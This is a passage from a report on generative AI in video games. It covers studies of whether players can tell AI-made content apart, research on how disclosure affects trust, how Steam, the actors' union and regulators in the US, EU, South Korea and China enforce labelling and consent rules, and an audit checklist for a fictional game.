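*Playing the Imitation Game* tests whether players can recognise AI-made content without a label. Bazzaz and Cooper recruited Americans through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and kept 142 complete responses. Each person played six short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* or the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. Humans designed half of the levels in the pool, and six published generators made the rest. After each level, players guessed whether a human or AI had made it and rated the experience.

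They guessed correctly 53% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Frequent players were more confident than others but no more accurate, and people who rarely play did slightly better. The same clue often led players to opposite answers. When one level put an enemy right beside the starting point, one player thought it was a human prank, while another insisted that no human would design a game that way.

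Players' enjoyment was strongly linked to whether they believed a human or an AI had made a level. On a five-point scale, levels they believed were human-made scored 3.72 for fun and 2.84 for frustration, while those they believed were AI-made scored 2.92 and 3.60. Who had actually made the level had no significant effect on any rating.

Suspecting that AI made a level may spoil it for players, or players who keep dying may get frustrated first and then blame a machine. Bazzaz and Cooper acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations because they did not tell players who had made each level. If the second explanation accounts for most of the result, it is bad news for developers who don't use AI, because players will blame AI for clumsy work by people.

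The test is also a limited guide to released games. The researchers removed generated levels with visible faults, and half of the levels took players less than 42 seconds. Some of the generators were constraint-based systems, which are not what most players mean by generative AI. Reviewers on Steam catch AI through faults such as malformed hands, so players are probably better at spotting AI when developers use it carelessly. Without a disclosure rule, developers who use AI carefully could usually keep quiet about it.

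### Trust after disclosure and after exposure

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people according to Verdict. Participants judged supervisors, professors, analysts, creative workers and others who had used AI for a task, and consistently trusted those who disclosed it less than those who did not. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants lost even more trust when somebody else revealed the AI use, so keeping quiet may be less sensible than it looks.

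None of these experiments was about games, and a player's relationship with a studio is looser than a student's with a professor. Still, the ordering matches what Steam reviewers wrote about concealment. As a rough calculation, suppose exposure reduces trust in a studio twice as much as disclosure does, and undetected AI doesn't reduce it. A studio that cared only about trust would then do better to hide its AI if the chance of discovery was below one half.

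Undisclosed use of a copied voice is probably more likely to be discovered than most other AI content. The actor knows which lines they recorded, colleagues know the voice, and fans compare versions, as they did with Lara Croft's French lines. Nobody is similarly placed to recognise a generated background painting. The argument for voluntary disclosure is therefore stronger for copied actors than for most other AI content, while disclosure of invented voices and faces depends more on an enforced rule.

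According to the University of Arizona, it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as people get used to AI. The unchanged 55% ratio on Steam is weak evidence that it had not faded among game buyers by mid-2026, though the ratio also reflects the games' quality.

### Voices and characters

The Steam studies put a game whose lead speaks in a cloned voice in the same group as one with a generated picture in its menu. Few disclosures mention voice-over, so the combined results are very weak evidence of how players respond to AI voices. In the reviews that Bazzaz and Cooper coded, however, some players complained that robotic delivery broke their immersion. Another mocked a character billed as an "AI Companion" for its crude text-to-speech voice, saying that real AI models could do much better.

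Players responded more warmly when the AI did something a script could not. One reviewer praised a storytelling game in which a language model plays an arrogant king who insults the player's stories. Another loved talking with AI characters. This suggests that players may receive the live shopkeeper in *Harbour Nine* better than the captain, whose generated lines could have been recorded by an actor. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it cannot show that players in general feel this way.

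Live AI characters can also make mistakes that affect play. In *Large Language Models in Game Development* (2026), participants tried two games in which a language model's output affected their progress. They found the games more personal, but wrong output felt unfair, and one participant said that players were then "just trying to figure out how the AI thinks". If an AI shopkeeper promises a discount that the game does not apply, a truthful disclosure on the store page will not make up for the mistake.

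Two older findings cited in *Playing the Imitation Game* suggest that a label on a good voice clone would tell players something they could not hear for themselves, and that some would enjoy the character less for knowing it. Merritt and colleagues found that people enjoyed playing with teammates they presumed to be human more than with identical teammates controlled by a computer. Barrington and colleagues (2025) found, as their title states, that *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Research on talking game characters is still at an early stage. *Dialogs with GenAI NPCs* (Zargham, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) explored how players interact with these characters in a virtual-reality game, which is a separate question from how players react to disclosure.

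Neither the Steam studies nor the surveys tested whether players mind less when they know that the actor agreed and was paid. That seems the most useful thing to find out, because it would show whether the sentence about consent in the *Harbour Nine* statement helps the studio.

A studio or university could test how players respond to AI disclosures with a single game scene. Each player would hear a character voiced by either an actor's recording or an AI replica of the actor's voice. They would see no notice, a plain notice that the voice is AI-generated, or a notice that also describes the actor's consent and pay. The researchers would need about 290 players per version to detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share who would recommend the game. Telling some players that a real recording is AI-generated would let the researchers separate the effect of the label from the effect of the voice,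 but they would have to explain the deception afterwards.

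## How the rules are enforced

Players and actors have exposed much of the undeclared AI content described so far by noticing malformed hands or a voice that sounded wrong. Valve, the unions and the regulators have more power than players, but they depend heavily on what studios tell them.

### What Valve can see and do

On 3 November 2026 Valve told developers that its reviewers check before release whether games properly disclose AI use, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Reviewers can easily notice a shopkeeper who answers whatever the player asks, or a portrait with six fingers, but they can't tell from a well-made voice recording whether an actor spoke the lines. They also have many games to check, about 1,870 a month based on the 63,600 releases in CriticalPixel's figures.

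If a reviewer objects, the developer has to fix the problem before release. Valve advises developers to submit a store page at least seven business days before they want it live, to leave time for changes, but in November reviews were taking up to 12 business days. A question about AI could therefore delay a game's launch. Such delays are probably the most common penalty on Steam, though outsiders rarely hear of them.

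After release, Valve relies on reports. The Steam overlay, which players can open during a game, has a button for reporting illegal content from live AI, according to PC Gamer. PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* quotes the January 2026 form, under which Valve will pull a game if its developer fails to install guardrails. That penalty applies to what a live character might generate, not to a missing declaration. Valve's documentation describes the survey more mildly, as a way for staff to see whether a product "requires any updates". A studio that forgot to declare the captain would probably have to correct its page but could keep selling the game.

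The known refusals and removals date from Valve's earlier, stricter policy. Valve rejected a game submitted in 2023 with "a few assets that were fairly obviously AI generated", according to PC Gamer's *Valve is scrutinizing games with AI assets on Steam*. Niche Gamer's *Steam bans game over removed AI feature* reports that Valve permanently removed *Heard of the Story?*. Its developer complained that the AI feature had worked only if players supplied their own access key to an AI service, and that the studio had already taken it out. Valve's side of the story is missing. Both cases concerned who owned the AI output, and neither developer was accused of concealing AI use. No removal for undeclared AI appears to have become public since the current policy began in January 2024.

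Corrections after exposure are easier to find. Pabisz (2026), in *Wysyp gier wykorzystujących AI na Steamie to już smutny fakt*, describes a battle painting in *Crimson Desert* with deformed people and horses, and leftover chatbot instructions in the text of *The Alters*. Both studios said, as Sandfall had about *Clair Obscur*, that temporary material had slipped through quality control. Pabisz finds this believable because a hurried designer can easily forget to replace a texture months later. He may be right, but a studio that had deliberately hidden its AI use would offer the same excuse.

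Pressure to disclose sometimes comes from a former colleague. The publisher Saber added a disclosure to *Rideshare Stimulator* while its chief executive was feuding in public with a writer who claims that ChatGPT replaced her, according to GamesRadar+'s *Saber finally adds AI disclosure to Rideshare Stimulator*. Chalk (2026) reported in *Iron Man AI disclosure appears on Steam listing* that a statement on the Steam page for Electronic Arts' *Iron Man* game, saying the developers may have used generative AI, disappeared within hours in December 2026. Nobody explained the change, so outsiders could not tell which version was the mistake.

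Other stores may have nothing to enforce. Epic's own store showed no comparable disclosure in November 2025, according to The Dispute Index.

### What the actors' union can do

Under the Interactive Media Agreement, the union learns about replicas mainly from the studio's usage report. But a studio that conceals a replica will not report it, and an actor who receives no report cannot tell whether the studio hid a replica or never used one.

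SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a bulletin for members on the contract for smaller studios, states that outsiders have no technology for tracking replicas automatically. The union instead has a right to demand information, because studios under that contract must cooperate in determining how they used a replica.

The union can file a grievance, and if the two sides cannot settle the dispute, it can go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules on it. Money claims are the simplest. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a studio must pay performers within 12 business days of the work or the paperwork, whichever comes later. If it misses that deadline, it owes preset damages, which grow if it still does not pay after notice.

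Claims about an undeclared copy are much harder to prove. The contract's test is whether the result is identifiable as the performer, so an arbitrator may have to listen to the captain's growl and decide whether it is identifiable as the actor, even if the actor's name appears in the studio's own files.

If an employer breaches its duty to bargain, the union can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. The board can order the employer to negotiate and to make up lost pay, but it cannot impose a fine. The charge over *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader never led to an order because the union reportedly withdrew it.

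Striking has been the union's most effective way to apply pressure, but the current contract lasts until October 2028. Until then, the union will mostly have to rely on reports and grievances to enforce the terms it won.

### New York's advertising penalties

An advertiser who leaves out New York's synthetic performer label faces a civil penalty of $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. These sums would be minor for a headphone company unless each showing of the advertisement counts as a separate violation. Croke Fairchild point out that the statute does not define a violation. If the company ran one unlabelled video of the *Harbour Nine* presenter in 200 places, it would owe $1,000 for a single violation or $996,000 if each placement counted separately.

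The statute does not name an enforcer or expressly give viewers and actors a right to sue. Croke Fairchild expect the state's attorney general to enforce it under general powers, and ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* also treats the attorney general as the enforcer. ArentFox Schiff advise advertisers to assume that the law applies to anything New Yorkers can see, wherever the company is based, but Croke Fairchild think its geographic reach is an open question, because the new duty omits the words "in this state", which appear in an older part of the same section. Advertisers with national campaigns should probably follow the more cautious advice, since a label costs almost nothing.

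Neither firm mentions any penalty under the law. On 31 August 2026, less than three months after the law took effect, Croke Fairchild knew of no guidance from the attorney general and no major lawsuit challenging it. They expect that an advertiser may challenge the law as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

California's SB 1050, a similar bill, was heading for a vote in the state Assembly in July 2026. It would apply even if the advertiser did not know about the synthetic performer, and private parties could enforce it through consumer laws. Competitors and consumer lawyers could then bring cases that an attorney general has no time for. Advertisers would need to check whether it became law.

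Using the presenter to give a fake customer testimonial is much riskier than leaving off a label. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, prohibits fabricated customer testimonials, and Croke Fairchild warns that its penalties go well beyond New York's. If the presenter posed as a delighted customer who had played for 40 hours, labeling him as AI-generated would not make the testimonial lawful.

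### Lawsuits by the people copied

Consent laws mostly leave enforcement to the person whose voice or face a company copied. That person has to discover the copy, find out who made it and pay a lawyer. Lehrman and Sage discovered the clones of their voices two years before a court ruled that their case against Lovo could go ahead.

A lawsuit may not recover enough money to be worth the trouble. California's section 3344 has long set minimum damages of $750, less than the $800 that the captain's actor earned for his afternoon in the non-union example. He can claim more if he proves a larger loss, as well as the studio's profits from the copy. The union rate of $9,352 for the same lines would help show what the work was worth. But the winning side recovers its legal fees, so he might have to pay the studio's if he lost.

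Courts have produced more visible results than any labelling authority covered in this report. The Beijing Internet Court awarded an audiobook narrator 250,000 yuan, one of the few known sums. The fixed minimum damages in California's chatbot law should make small cases more worthwhile to bring.

### Fines in Europe, South Korea and China

The EU's AI Act has the largest maximum fine. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the transparency duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a studio with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the rules can complain to them, so an actor or a player can start a case without paying for a lawsuit. The duties are too new to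 have much of an enforcement record.

South Korea's AI Basic Act caps fines at a much lower 30 million won, about $20,000. The government announced a grace period of at least a year, so it should not issue any fines before 22 January 2027.

China's labelling measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to existing laws. Chinese regulators act quickly and on a large scale. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, before the measures took effect, the national internet regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products. App stores in China check labelling before listing an app, so a foreign studio that breaks the rule is more likely to have its submission rejected than to be fined.

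### Why breaches are hard to prove

An audio file does not show how it was made unless the generator left a mark. Older voice lines have no such mark, and a studio that runs a voice model on its own computers can leave it out. Converting a game's audio to another format can remove a mark stored as metadata. A watermark in the sound itself lasts longer, but an investigator needs the right tool to read it.

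Listening is an unreliable way to identify AI voices. In voice-clone experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

Detection software helps less than its accuracy suggests, because most lines in most games are genuine. Suppose the French version of *Harbour Nine* has 10,000 lines, of which the agency secretly generated 100. A detector that catches 90% of synthetic lines and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would flag 90 synthetic lines and 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. The studio could still check the 585 flagged lines against session recordings, but it could not accuse the agency on the detector's results alone.

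A detector also cannot show whether anyone agreed to the copy. It might well flag the *Witcher 3* lines that AI adjusted with Jacek Rozenek's permission, but not a skilled human imitation of an actor who had refused.

Proof of consent is mostly records, and the studio holds nearly all of them, including the signed forms, session files, voice models and generation logs. The actor has a copy of the form and perhaps a usage report. Valve has the survey answers, and the voice generator's supplier may keep a log of prompts.

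New York's duty to label depends on actual knowledge, and Croke Fairchild acknowledges that a company's careful records may establish that knowledge. It recommends keeping them anyway, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court. Legislators dropped a phrase from the original bill that would have counted the knowledge of an advertiser's agents and employees. If a junior designer knew that the presenter was synthetic but the marketing director did not, it is unclear whether the company had actual knowledge.

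| Regime | Who is likely to notice a breach | Sanction | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Reviewers, players, former staff | Delay, forced correction, removal | Refusals and a removal under the pre-2024 policy; later disclosures after exposure |
| Game actors' contract | The actor, from the usage report; the union | Grievance, arbitration, damages for late pay, strike | Strike of 2024–25 |
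| US labour law | The union | Order to bargain and make up pay | *Fortnite* charge, reportedly withdrawn |
| Consent laws | The person copied, colleagues, fans | Damages, court orders | Beijing award; Lovo claims allowed to proceed; Tokyo ruling |
| New York advertising law | Viewers, competitors, the attorney general | $1,000, then $5,000 per violation | In force since June 2026; no official guidance by 31 August |
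| Chatbot laws | Users, parents, regulators | At least $1,000 per violation in California; up to $25,000 in New York; up to 200,000 yuan in China | New York's larger penalties begin in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Anyone, by complaint to a national authority | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | All duties in full effect since 2 December 2026 |
| South Korea | Users, the ministry | Up to 30 million won | Grace period until at least January 2027 |
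| China, labelling | App stores, the internet regulator | Penalties under existing laws | Campaign in 2025 against more than 3,500 AI products |
| Awards | Players, journalists | Loss of the prize | *Clair Obscur* lost two prizes |

### Auditing *Harbour Nine*

An auditor examining the game just before its 1 March 2027 release should start with the studio's files and use listening tests only to find gaps in them.

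1. Draw 300 spoken lines at random, in every language, and trace each to a dated session or a generation log. If all 300 match, it is 95% certain that no more than about 1% of the lines lack a source.
2. Read the captain's and shopkeeper's consent forms beside the finished script. Each needs its own signature, and the shopkeeper's must mention live talk.
3. Check the pay: eight session fees for the captain's 2,400 lines and 7.5 for the shopkeeper. Put the usage reports in the calendar for 30 May.
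4. Ask for the prompts and reference pictures behind the presenter. A real person's name or photograph among them means that the presenter may be a copy.
5. Compare the Steam statement with the current build. Repeat this after every update.
6. Talk to the shopkeeper for an hour and try to make her swear. Confirm that the notice appears before her first reply, that the switch to recorded lines works, and that players in New York get live talk only after an age check.
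7. Look at every advertisement that uses the presenter, including the headphone company's. Check the labels and reject any that shows the presenter as a satisfied customer.
8. Get a signed statement from each supplier listing the AI tools it used, and test the French agency's against its session files.
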